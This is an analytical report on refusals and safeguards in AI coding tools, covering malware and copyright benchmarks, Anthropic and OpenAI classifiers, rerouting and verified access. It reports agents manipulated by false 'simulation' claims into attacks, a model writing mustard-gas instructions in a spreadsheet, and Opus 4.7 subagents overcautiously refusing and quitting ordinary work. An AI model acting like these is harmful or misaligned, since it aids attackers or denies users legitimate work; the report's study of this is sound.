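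The two kinds of request also differ in how much harm a response can add. Someone who asks for a translation already has the malware, which in this case is also public on GitHub. In most of the completion requests, the missing part averaged 3.8 lines. Chen and colleagues counted any completion as harmful, even if the new lines were harmless alone, because they form a malicious program when combined with the supplied code. That matches OpenAI's rule against filling in the missing parts of harmful material, but a model that wrote ransomware from a one-line description would help an attacker more than one that added four lines to a nearly finished program. The 11.52% is better evidence that models failed to recognise malware than that code-to-code requests are more dangerous.

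Models refused only 13.99% of requests for phishing code, the lowest rate of any category. A phishing page imitates a real login page to collect people's passwords, so most of its code is the same as that of any login page. It is malicious because of whose page it imitates and where it sends the passwords, which might take only a line or two of code to specify. Models were best at refusing requests for code that exploits vulnerabilities. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of data on finding and repairing vulnerabilities, although exploit code may also be easier to recognise.

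Specialising a model in code didn't reliably improve refusal. CodeLlama 13B, which Meta built by training Llama 2 further on mostly code, refused 30.66% of all requests, compared with 48.84% for Llama 2 13B. This fits the evidence that later fine-tuning weakens refusals. However, DeepSeek-Coder had the second-highest refusal rate of the 11 models. Chen and colleagues also recommend larger models, based on comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B with Llama 2 7B, which refused 38.27%. OpenAI hasn't published the sizes of its two models, so only the Llama 2 pair is known to differ in size.

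It is hard to tell whether current models still refuse malware requests less often when the prompt includes code. OpenAI's training data for codex-1 included malware-related code snippets, which is roughly the remedy that Chen and colleagues propose. But neither OpenAI's malware scores for codex-1 nor Anthropic's tests of Claude Code separate prompts that contain code from prompts that describe it. The agents in JAWS-Bench accepted most malicious requests even when they started with an empty project, so supplied code isn't the only problem. Researchers could settle the question by giving a recent model each request both with code and as a description, then publishing the two refusal rates.

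### Anthropic's tests of Claude Code

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic, which tests its models as coding agents before release. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes a set of 122 requests. Half break Anthropic's usage policy and should be refused, including requests for malware, denial-of-service code and software that monitors people without their consent. The other half are sensitive but permitted, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities or analysing the results of a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break into a system). Each model had Claude Code's usual tools and system prompt and received every request ten times. Anthropic switched off the additional safeguards that may protect the product in normal use, so the results mainly reflect the model's own behaviour.

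The first four rows of the table come from that system card. The last two come from *Claude Code*, a page of notes on Anthropic's results for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. The reminder in those two rows is an extra instruction connected with the agent's file-reading tool.

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Dual-use and benign tasks completed | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.00% | 99.82% | Claude Code system prompt |
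| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 91.55% | Claude Code system prompt |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% | Claude Code system prompt |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.42% | 99.82% | Claude Code system prompt |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 96.72% | 92.75% | Without file-reading reminder |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.94% | 97.47% | With file-reading reminder |

The figures for Mythos Preview are second-hand, but they fit Anthropic's own description. According to Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, as reproduced in *claude fable 5*, Mythos 5 scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on safety tests for coding and computer use. It also falls between them in both columns of the table.

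The last two rows can't show whether the reminder works, because they compare different models. Sonnet 4.6 with the reminder refused far fewer malicious requests than Mythos Preview without it, presumably because the models were trained differently. To measure the reminder's effect, Anthropic would have to test the same model with and without it.

Comparisons between the two parts of the table are also risky, because Anthropic warns that updates to the test changed the scores of earlier models. Still, the table is consistent with Anthropic's report that Sonnet 5 refuses more requests of both kinds than Sonnet 4.6.

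Small differences between the first four models probably mean very little. With 61 malicious requests, each one accounts for 1.6 percentage points, so Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 differ by at most one refusal. Sonnet 5 refused about two more malicious requests than Opus 5 and completed about five fewer legitimate tasks.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how rare malicious requests are. The hypothetical assistant described earlier received 10 malicious requests and 50 legitimate ones that touched on security. On average, Sonnet 5 would stop about 0.3 more of those malicious requests than Opus 5 and fail on about four more of the legitimate ones. Most companies would probably prefer Opus 5, but a company that expected many attackers, or very capable ones, might prefer Sonnet 5.

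Opus 5's average also doesn't measure how easily a persistent user could succeed. Anthropic ran each request ten times, so it could also report how many requests succeeded at least once.

Anthropic got these results by testing its own models with prompts it hasn't published. Keeping the prompts private makes it harder for other developers to train on them, but it also means outsiders can't check whether the malicious requests are difficult or the permitted ones realistic. Anthropic's description of the test doesn't cover how it scores an agent that writes several files and then declines to continue. OpenAI's higher scores for codex-1 don't show that it was safer than Claude, because the two companies used different prompts.

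Model rankings differ even among Anthropic's own tests. In its automated behavioural audit, which covers a much wider range of situations than the Claude Code test, Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model Anthropic tested. In the Claude Code test, however, it refused the smallest share of malicious requests of the four models. A good general score for resisting misuse is therefore weak evidence of how a model handles malware requests.

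Newer models seem to lean further towards helping. When Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it reported that the model had the highest completion rate on dual-use and benign security tasks of the models it compared, and the lowest refusal rate on malicious requests. In November it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share the same underlying model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on their system card, thezvi notes some decline on the card's measures of harmlessness but doesn't find it worrying, because most of the scores are still very high and the model may sometimes be right where the scoring rules are wrong. That view is reasonable for harmlessness in general, but there is less room for decline on malicious code, because the earlier models already complied with about one request in ten.

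One explanation is that Anthropic relies more on the safeguards around the model and so worries less about trained refusals. This could be sensible for a product that Anthropic runs itself. But the refusal rates of the bare model and the finished product may increasingly diverge as a result, so readers need to know which of the two a published rate describes.

### Harm spread over several requests

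A malicious program usually consists of parts that look harmless by themselves, such as code that lists files, encrypts them or sends data to a server. If a user asks for the parts separately, the model may never receive a request that it should clearly refuse. Even PurpCode-32B, whose training included such conversations, complied in some of them.

Anthropic's tests on elections suggest how much difference gradual escalation can make. Opus 5 gave harmless responses to all 300 single requests that broke Anthropic's rules on elections. In 120 longer conversations, where a simulated user gradually escalated, it responded appropriately 91% of the time. These results are only indirect evidence about malware. The two tests used different prompts and scoring, and most of the 12 scenarios behind the conversations had nothing to do with programming, although one involved writing code to help clone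 the voices of elected officials. Still, there is no obvious reason why gradual escalation would be easier to notice in code.

A model can recognise harmful requests more reliably if it considers what each part could be used for. Anthropic observed that Opus 5 was more consistent than Opus 4.8 at recognising when a seemingly benign part of a request could serve a harmful purpose. When a user asked for tweets reacting to a debate, written in the voices of invented people, Opus 5 declined because the tweets could serve as templates for a fake grassroots campaign. But a model that is suspicious of every part will refuse a lot of legitimate work. A novelist or a teacher might ask for the same tweets, and a programmer has ordinary reasons to want code that encrypts files.

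Progress on one kind of harmful request doesn't guarantee progress on another. In multi-turn conversations, Opus 5.5 improved on requests about biological weapons but got worse on requests about tracking and surveillance, the area closest to spyware.

Coding agents could make the problem harder to avoid, because they now divide work among themselves. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed an operating system over eight days. A subagent that receives one small task may know very little about the whole project, even if the user has hidden nothing. The coordinating model is much better placed to recognise a malicious project, so the checks should probably be concentrated there. Anthropic's Claude Code test seems to give a single agent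 a single request, so it provides little evidence of how well that would work.

### Refusals that don't carry over to tool use

A model can refuse a request in conversation and then carry it out when operating a computer. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface, the model wrote detailed instructions for making mustard gas in an Excel spreadsheet and kept the accounts of a criminal gang. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet*, Anthropic had rarely or never seen such behaviour in text-only conversations, and Opus 4.5 behaved similarly in the same setting. Anthropic concluded that its standard training is probably less effective in graphical interfaces.

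In the mustard gas case, the harm was in the text itself, and recognising instructions for making a chemical weapon takes no specialist knowledge. A model that refuses to write them in a chat window has evidently learned that they are dangerous, so its failure to refuse when filling in a spreadsheet can't come from a lack of understanding. More likely, the model learned to refuse in situations similar to those in its refusal training, and filling in a spreadsheet was too different.

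Anthropic's later scores also suggest that models need separate refusal training in each setting. Besides running the Claude Code test, the company tests agents that operate a computer through a screen or a command line on 112 harmful tasks. The tasks cover surveillance and unauthorised data collection, harmful content, and large-scale abuse.

| Model | Malicious Claude Code requests refused | Harmful computer-use tasks refused |
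|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.94% | 84.82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 84.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.42% | 81.70% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.00% | 93.75% |

Between Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5, refusals rose by more than 11 points in Claude Code but stayed the same in computer use. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, they rose in computer use but not in Claude Code. The Sonnet 4.6 figure for Claude Code comes from an earlier version of the test and is less reliable than the others. The two tests also cover different harms. Anthropic says that Opus 5's gains came mainly from tasks about compiling information on private individuals and producing fraudulent documents, which have little to do with malware. Still, if models learned one general habit of refusing, the two scores should rise roughly together.

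Models refuse more reliably when the whole task is plainly harmful. Anthropic also asks its models to run two simulated social media campaigns, one to discourage voting and one to inflame divisions between groups. The fully trained versions of Opus 5, Sonnet 5, Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 refused to take part. Versions with reduced safety training could do much of the work, with median scores of 18.5 to 26 out of 32, so the refusals weren't simply due to a lack of ability. The agents had plenty of tools in this test too, so tool use alone doesn't stop safety training from working. Refusals seem to be weakest when the setting is unfamiliar and the violation is less obvious.

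A model's refusals may not hold when a developer adapts it for a new tool. OpenAI, for example, created separate malware data for codex-1 even though some of o3's chat training had carried over. The safest approach is to repeat the refusal tests in the setting where people will use the model, with the same tools and system prompt.

### False claims about purpose

Some attackers tell the model openly what they want it to do but lie about why, or about who has agreed to it. Mediasat reports that in August 2026 hackers convinced the agent in Cursor, a programming tool, that a break-in was a simulation, and used it to attack seven companies. Mediasat mentions the case only in passing, and doesn't name the model behind the agent, say whether the agent declined any part of the work, or explain how the attacks were discovered. These details would help to show whether the agent missed warning signs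 or there were none.

The case shows why better recognition of malicious code can't solve the whole problem. An agent that believes it is in a simulation may still understand that it is breaking into a computer. Security professionals break into computers with permission, and their commands can be identical. Anthropic's list of tasks that Claude should help with includes testing websites for vulnerabilities, and Opus 5 completed 99.82% of the tasks in that category. Someone who falsely claimed to own a website would presumably get much the same help as its owner.

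Refusing all such requests would also turn away the people who defend those websites. Asking about the purpose wouldn't have helped, since the hackers had already given a false one.

Coding agents have an advantage over chat models because they can inspect the systems they are working on, whereas a chat model has only the user's account. A simulated company is unlikely to have years of real customer records or a working website with current visitors. An agent that notices such things could stop and ask for evidence of permission, as a human security tester should before touching an unfamiliar system. It would have to give its own observations more weight than the user's account throughout a long task.

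Training an agent to doubt every simulation wouldn't be a complete defence, because companies use realistic simulations for training and testing, and the agent would get in the way of that work. For the most dangerous tasks, someone outside the conversation probably has to check who the user is and what they have permission to do.

### Evidence of misuse

Real cases complement benchmarks by showing what attackers actually try, but they are a poor way to estimate how often refusals fail. The published cases include only attacks that got far enough to matter and were then discovered. They leave out requests that a model refused, after which the attacker may have given up or switched to another model, and attacks that nobody noticed.

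Statistics about the general level of crime have a different weakness, which is that they don't show how much a model contributed. Chen and colleagues cite a report by SlashNext, a security company, that attackers had used ChatGPT to write scripts for sending emails automatically, and that malicious phishing emails had increased by 1,265% since ChatGPT's release. The increase could have had many causes. Even if ChatGPT contributed a great deal, better refusals might not have prevented the increase, because a script that sends emails automatically has many legitimate uses and a model would usually be right to write one.

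Reports of misuse are most useful for judging refusals when they include the requests the model declined as well as those it fulfilled. If a model refused nine times and then complied with a reworded version of the same request, its developer should make refusals more consistent. If it never refused because each request looked legitimate, more refusal training would probably do little except block honest users. The developer would do better to monitor each account's activity for suspicious patterns that a model can't detect from a single conversation.

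## Safeguards around the model and the legitimate work they block

A coding product can stop malicious requests that the model would fulfil. Its developer can insert instructions into the prompt, have a safeguard classifier screen requests and responses, and check who users are before giving them wider access. An inserted instruction only directs the model's attention to material it could already read. A classifier can block a request or response even if the model would comply. Identity checks give the developer facts about the user that the text of the exchange can't establish. Each safeguard also hinders some legitimate programming.

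### The file-reading reminder in Claude Code

Anthropic's Claude Code attached a reminder to each file the agent read, telling the model to consider whether the file was malware. This has some merit because the best evidence of harm is often in the file rather than the request, and the model sees the reminder just as it reads that file. But the reminder helps only if the model can recognise malware and might otherwise not check for it. It also can't block anything, because it is only text in the prompt.

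In April 2026, the month Anthropic released Opus 4.7, users reported on GitHub (issue 49363) that subagents running the new model treated the reminder as a ban on editing any code. In *Regression*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, one user describes the problem when generating code with Claude Managed Agents, another Anthropic product. After each read, the model checked the file for malware and found it harmless, but still treated the reminder as a ban on writing or extending code, and quit. The user was charged for every such session.

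Anthropic presumably meant the ban to apply only to malware. In its Opus 4.7 announcement, Anthropic says the model takes instructions literally where earlier models interpreted them loosely or skipped parts, so old prompts can produce unexpected results. A badly worded reminder that worked with older models might therefore have failed with the new one. This can't be the whole explanation, because users called the fault a regression, which implies that Anthropic had fixed it before.

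Another user in the discussion told Claude that the code wasn't malware, and Claude stopped scanning the files. Often no user is watching a subagent to correct it. The safeguard is also weaker if the model accepts such corrections, since someone working on real malware could tell it the same thing.

The reminder costs money even when the model interprets it correctly. If a model writes 100 tokens about malware for each file and reads 300 files, it produces 30,000 extra tokens, nearly all about files nobody had reason to suspect. One commenter suggested running the check separately and deleting it from the conversation when a file passes. The check would still cost money, but the conversation would no longer contain an instruction that the model could misapply to the rest of the task.

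A different commenter compared the reminder to an insurance policy that protects Anthropic and burdens its users. The comparison is a little unfair, because refusing to extend malware mainly protects the people it would be used against. But the reminder does burden users, and there is little public evidence that they get much in return. The published Claude Code scores don't isolate its effect. The evidence against it is also thin, since the refusal rate in the GitHub complaint is one user's estimate. It is unclear whether Anthropic has since removed or reworded the reminder.

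### The classifier released with Opus 4.7

A classifier doesn't rely on the model to interpret an instruction. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with safeguards that automatically detect and block requests suggesting prohibited or high-risk cybersecurity uses. It had just restricted access to a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Bathgate, in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, Anthropic credited Mythos Preview with finding thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic wanted to try the new safeguards with users of the less capable Opus 4.7 before releasing models like Mythos widely.

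Anthropic blocked plainly malicious activities, such as ransomware development, and also activities it called high-risk dual use. Its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* gives exploiting vulnerabilities and developing offensive security tools as examples of the latter. Anthropic acknowledged that both have legitimate defensive uses, but blocked them by default and invited defenders to apply for an exemption.

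Users also reported errors well outside this category. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes asking Claude Code to look for interesting patterns in the new configuration options for git hooks, which are scripts that the version-control program git runs automatically. Claude Code returned an error for an apparent violation of Anthropic's usage policy, with a link to the exemption form. Hooks matter for security because they run commands on a programmer's machine, but Helton was asking about their configuration options, not for help with an attack.

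SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which summarises an article in The Register, reports more than 30 GitHub complaints in April 2026 that Claude Code had flagged apparently harmless content. Users said it blocked material from a cybersecurity teaching lab, ordinary software development conversations, prompts in Russian and structural biology work. Some said that when they used Claude through its API, the system ignored exemptions Anthropic had already approved.

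We can't calculate a false refusal rate from thirty reports without knowing how many requests the classifier screened. Most blocked users presumably don't file a report, and those who do may misjudge the cause. According to SC Media, complaints had been rising sharply since October 2025, six months before Opus 4.7 came out, so the new classifier can't explain the whole rise. Growth in the number of users may explain part of it.

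Some of the blocks look more like software faults than bad judgments about security. In *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a report on the forum for the Cursor programming tool, a user says that changing a flag from true to false or writing "Hello, world!" could trigger a policy error, and that the error became more frequent even when they repeated the same prompt. A classifier that judged each prompt alone should treat identical prompts roughly alike, so either it was also judging something else, such as the earlier conversation, or something was broken. Another Cursor user, in *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, got the error on every interaction while building a web calculator. In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, thezvi also mentions bugs at the model's release and strange refusals that Anthropic had only partly fixed.

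The cause makes no difference to the person building the calculator, but it matters to the developer. Loosening the classifier's rules wouldn't repair a fault in the connection between Cursor and Anthropic, and would only let through more of the requests that the classifier had correctly blocked.

### Rerouting requests to a weaker model

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it sent requests that its classifiers flagged as suspicious to the older GPT-5.2, which was less capable at cybersecurity, instead of blocking them. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic, possibly including activity unrelated to security. A programmer whose request is wrongly flagged still gets an answer instead of an error, but the code may be worse if the task is hard.

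Rerouting is also harder to notice. At first, only a test version of the Codex command-line tool displayed an alert, although the request logs also showed which model had answered. Without an alert, a user may blame the model for a poor answer and never report the false positive, so the developer doesn't get the information it needs to improve the classifier.

Anthropic learned how strongly users object to hidden limits in June 2026, in a dispute over help with building advanced language models. Its system card disclosed that Claude Fable and Mythos would give less effective help with this work without telling the user. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reports that Anthropic apologised after an outcry and made the safeguard visible, but kept the restriction. Visible notices also help attackers, because they reveal which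 wording gets through. The notices still seem worthwhile in a programming tool, since programmers need to know which model wrote their code.

*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that repeated flags could also lead OpenAI to reroute all of a Codex account's requests, and refers to dozens of false positives reported on GitHub. Monitoring the whole account can help catch someone who splits a malicious program into harmless-looking parts, but a few mistaken flags on a security task can then degrade the user's unrelated work. OpenAI said early on that it planned to check requests individually in most cases, which would limit the damage from a mistake but make a malicious program split across requests harder to detect.

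### Access for verified professionals

A defender and an attacker can send the same request, such as one to find vulnerabilities in "my code". OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) therefore proposed considering the user's identity as well as the request.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program began in April 2026 with a single level of access. It now has three, according to Anthropic.

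| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, developing exploits and offensive tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, but reviews are running late |
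| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Programmers don't need any of these tiers for everyday secure development. Anthropic says anyone can use its general models to review code, find vulnerabilities in their own source code and patch known problems. Even the highest tier doesn't allow denial-of-service attacks, extortion, mass destruction of data or any request with a stated malicious intent. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

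Individuals prove their identity with a government document and sometimes a live photograph. Organisations supply registration details and describe their security work. For Red Team Access, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers, and provide evidence such as a client reference or a redacted test report. Anthropic also requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls.

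Many of these requirements protect the account itself. An approved account is valuable to an attacker because fewer of its requests are blocked, and stealing one may be easier than getting approval under a false name. For this reason, the companies also restrict how people sign in. Anthropic planned to stop accepting long-lived access keys, even for Defense Access, from 15 December 2026, and OpenAI requires individual users to have a physical security key.

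Verification still doesn't tell the developer whether a particular test has the owner's permission. Anthropic asks in-house red teams, which imitate attackers to test their own organisation, to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. A dishonest team could lie about this, but a named company with a reputation and a contract has much more to lose than the anonymous hackers who told Cursor's agent that their break-in was a simulation.

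Customers must also normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. That data could include details of vulnerabilities they have not yet fixed. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form excluded organisations with agreements that it would retain none of their data. Anthropic has since made an exception for those already exempt from data retention for its Fable or Mythos models.

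### OpenAI's Daybreak and the limits on Astra

OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. When OpenAI introduced them in August 2026, Daybreak Blue gave approved defenders GPT-5.6 Sol without the system-level safeguards that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red gave access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to be better at specialised security tasks and to refuse fewer high-risk dual-use requests.

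Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work, such as bypassing a login or combining several vulnerabilities into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5%, and the Daybreak Blue version to 2%.

The last two figures differ surprisingly little, given that Daybreak Blue removes the outside safeguards. If the 1.5% was measured with those safeguards on, the model's own training must account for nearly all the refusals in this test. Daybreak Blue may still be useful for the defensive work it is meant for, such as malware analysis. The test concentrated on offensive techniques, so it may have missed the requests for which the outside safeguards mattered most.

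OpenAI restricted access further with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The widely available version reviews and patches code but refuses more advanced requests, such as creating proof-of-concept exploits, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A proof-of-concept exploit is a small program that shows that a vulnerability is real. Defenders use these programs to decide what to repair first and to check that a repair works, but an attacker may be able to turn one into a working attack.

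Fortune (2026) reported before the release that only a handful of partners would get Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI said access through Daybreak Blue would follow. In November 2026, OpenAI still applied Astra's standard safeguards to Daybreak Blue users and offered reduced refusals on Astra only to Daybreak Red users. Approved Blue users who wanted fewer refusals had to use GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna.

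### Who can't get verified

Verification systems reject some legitimate users. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher describes joining Anthropic's programme easily but failing OpenAI's check as an individual, even though the identity-verification step had succeeded. OpenAI's support staff said they had no way to escalate the case. OpenAI also admitted removing access from some individual Daybreak Blue users after it corrected a technical issue in its verification process. It apologised and asked them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

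Other exclusions are deliberate. OpenAI doesn't approve anyone under 18, and it doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic limits individuals to Defense Access, so even a highly skilled independent researcher can't get Red Team Access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because others might repurpose the capabilities. Each rule is easy to defend on its own, but together they favour established companies over students, hobbyists and small teams, who also do useful security work.

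Both companies warn that approved users may still have legitimate requests refused. OpenAI distinguishes between messages from safeguards outside the model and refusals by the model itself, and a user can't fix either by rewriting their application for approval.

### How often legitimate security work fails

Researchers began measuring false refusals by models before they began measuring false blocks by whole products. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 introduced a false refusal rate for security requests in 2024. Developers have made progress since then, and PurpCode-32B answered more than 90% of the legitimate CyberSecEval requests.

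Such scores can still be a poor guide to how a finished product performs. Claude Opus 5 completed nearly all the permitted tasks in Anthropic's Claude Code test, which left out the additional safeguards. If a classifier wrongly blocked 3% of those tasks, the product would complete about 97% of them, and users would encounter far more failures than the model's published score reflects.

Even a very accurate classifier could cause trouble for a coding agent, because a single task can involve many exchanges between the model and its tools. Suppose a classifier screens every exchange and wrongly blocks one in 1,000. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block during a task with 200 exchanges is

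1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

Real errors probably cluster in projects with suspicious content, such as a collection of malware samples, so most programmers would see fewer blocks than if errors were independent, and some security teams would see many more. Developers could publish the share of legitimate tasks their products interrupt, broken down by kind of work. That would be much more informative than a model's refusal rate or a count of complaints.

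The 1.5% response rate for GPT-5.6 Sol can't fill this gap. OpenAI doesn't want the general version to do advanced offensive work for unverified users, so it would count most of those refusals as correct, but they are all false refusals for a professional with permission to carry out the test. Any measured rate of false refusal in security work therefore depends on whether the researchers assume the user is authorised.

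### When blocking is worth the cost

The case for strict safeguards is that a successful attack can cost its victims far more than a false block costs a programmer. A developer that wants to minimise total harm should block a kind of request if

p × u × H > (1 − p) × D

Here p is the probability that the person asking is malicious, H is the harm they could do with the answer, D is the loss from blocking a legitimate user, and u is the share of H that blocking would prevent. The value of u is 1 if the attacker can't get the help anywhere else and close to 0 if another model would supply it at once.

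Suppose one request in 1,000 is malicious and each false block costs a programmer $50 in lost time. If blocking would prevent all the harm, it is worthwhile when the expected harm from a malicious request exceeds about $50,000. If it would prevent only a tenth of the harm, the threshold rises to about $500,000. The harm from ransomware could easily exceed either figure, while the harm from a simple network scanner probably wouldn't exceed the lower one.

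Developers have the most persuasive evidence about H. OpenAI says that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can discover new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step human guidance. That ability would be dangerous in an attacker's hands, even if nearly all users were honest. OpenAI sells the model, but it has an obvious commercial reason not to exaggerate a danger that makes it restrict its own product.

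Defenders have a good argument that a safeguard could hinder them more than it hinders attackers. When OpenAI launched its access programme, it predicted that many models with strong cyber abilities, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available. An attacker blocked by one company could then switch to a model without a classifier. A defender could switch too, but an employer might allow only certain products, and sending confidential code to an unfamiliar service is also risky.

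This argument is strongest for help that many models can already give. A classifier that blocks questions about git hooks, for example, prevents almost nothing. The argument is much weaker for abilities that only one or two models have, since even a temporary restriction could give defenders time to fix vulnerabilities before attackers can find them. It also depends on the safeguard stopping attackers. Bathgate doubts that it reliably does, because attackers can sometimes manipulate a model into giving help it is supposed to refuse.

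Neither company has published enough to settle the matter. Both admit that legitimate users lose work, and they have evidence of it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned before Astra's release that its safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse. The companies presumably know roughly how many malicious requests their classifiers block, but they couldn't tell from that number how many attackers gave up and how many went elsewhere.

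Anthropic also experimented with reducing Opus 4.7's cyber abilities during training. A model that can't write an exploit won't wrongly refuse to write one, and no prompt can make it write one. But approved defenders would lose this help too, because verifying them can't restore an ability the model doesn't have. Code review might also suffer, because finding a vulnerability and exploiting it require much of the same knowledge.

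Verified access improves the trade-off for people who can get it. Checking their identity lowers the share of malicious users among them, so the developer can remove blocks that would otherwise be justified. But it can make the trade-off worse for everyone else. As verified professionals stop using the general version for security work, malicious users make up a larger share of the people who still ask it for exploits, which makes a stricter block easier to justify. Students and independent researchers who can't get verified then look more suspicious, even though their behavior hasn't changed.

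## Copyright, licences and copied code

Checking who a user is does little to prevent copyright infringement, because a verified employee of a well-known company can accept a suggestion that copies a GPL-licensed function as easily as an anonymous user can. How the protected material gets into the conversation matters more. A user may openly ask for an infringing tool, such as a key generator, or paste protected material into the prompt and ask for a copy or translation. Users may also have the model rewrite licensed code to escape the licence. In other cases, the model reproduces memorised code that nobody requested. Refusals work well against requests for key generators but can't prevent unrequested copying. They are of limited use for pasted material and rewrites, where the same request is often legitimate.

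### Key generators and copy protection

A key generator produces licence keys that make a commercial program run as if the user had paid for it. Requests for one usually name the program or its licence check, which makes them easier for a model to recognise. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that even older models mostly gave harmless answers to such prompts.

Some people who ask for a key generator sell the software themselves and need to issue keys to their customers. In a well-designed scheme, the seller signs each key with a secret number, and the program checks the signature with a matching public number. The seller has the secret number and only needs code that signs keys with it. Someone who wants free copies of another company's program doesn't have that number, so they have to ask for a way around the check. A model can therefore write the signing code for anyone and refuse to help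 anyone bypass the check, without judging whether the user is telling the truth.

Requests to get around copy protection on books and films are harder to judge because some users have legitimate reasons. A blind reader, for example, may own an e-book that blocks screen readers. US law bans supplying tools that defeat copy protection, and the exemptions that regulators grant every three years cover only the use of such tools. A developer whose model writes the tool might therefore be in a worse legal position than the reader who runs it. The model could safely explain the exemption and suggest asking the publisher for an accessible edition.

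### Protected material in the prompt

*Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models take a copyright notice into account when a user pastes in protected text. The six models it tested are now obsolete, so the results are historical, but the design shows why such a test is difficult to apply to code.

Xu and colleagues collected 40 sources: ten books, ten film scripts, 15 news articles and five pieces of software documentation. They took extracts of three lengths, from 100 to 1,000 words, and presented each with its original copyright notice, with a plain "All Rights Reserved", or with no notice. Users asked the model to repeat, extract from, paraphrase or translate the text. Each request had three basic wordings, and each wording had ten rewrites, giving 43,200 samples in total. GPT-4 judged whether each response was a refusal, and its labels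 matched human labels in 98% of 200 sampled cases. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model refused.

| Model | Repeat | Extract | Paraphrase | Translate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 1.92 | 0.00 | 2.78 | 2.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.11 | 3.70 | 1.85 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00 | 2.90 | 2.94 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.22 | 12.04 | 13.89 | 3.85 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.63 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 4.67 |
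| GPT-4 Turbo | 53.33 | 4.67 | 0.00 | 19.05 |

Differences of a point or two mean little, since the judge's error rate was about 2%. GPT-4 Turbo refused more than half of the requests to repeat a text but none of the requests to paraphrase one, although publishing an unauthorised paraphrase can also infringe copyright. Xu and colleagues suggest that its safety training covered direct repetition more thoroughly than other requests. GPT-4 Turbo was also the only model that clearly responded to the notice. The other five behaved almost the same with the original notice, the plain one or none.

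The study also measured how much of the original wording appeared in each response, but these scores can mislead. One model answered a request to repeat a passage by naming the book and asking whether it had the right one. This response shared few words with the passage, so it looked compliant with copyright even though the model had simply failed to do the task.

Inserting the word "copyrighted" into the request made GPT-4 Turbo copy less. So did warning it not to follow instructions if the input contained copyrighted content, and the warning worked better when repeated ten times. Using both brought the average overlap with the original below 40%.

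It is doubtful that most of the responses Xu and colleagues counted as violations would harm anyone. For example, a user who asks for the first sentence of a passage they just pasted in already has that sentence. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they weren't applying a strict legal test, and OpenAI's rules generally permit transforming text the user supplied.

The test also contains very little code. The only software material is documentation for PyTorch, Hugging Face's BERT model, TensorFlow, pandas and NumPy, which makes up an eighth of the samples. The original notice on the TensorFlow page puts the content under a Creative Commons licence that allows reuse. A model that read this notice carefully should have agreed to translate the page, but the test would count the translation as a possible infringement.

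This problem would be much worse in a test on source code. Nearly every file in an open-source project is copyrighted, and many begin with a notice that grants permission on certain conditions. A coding agent that obeyed the warning about copyrighted content would refuse to work on almost any project. A better test would have a model translate or move files under various licences, and would count how often the model keeps the notice, which a refusal rate can't measure.

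### Detecting memorised code

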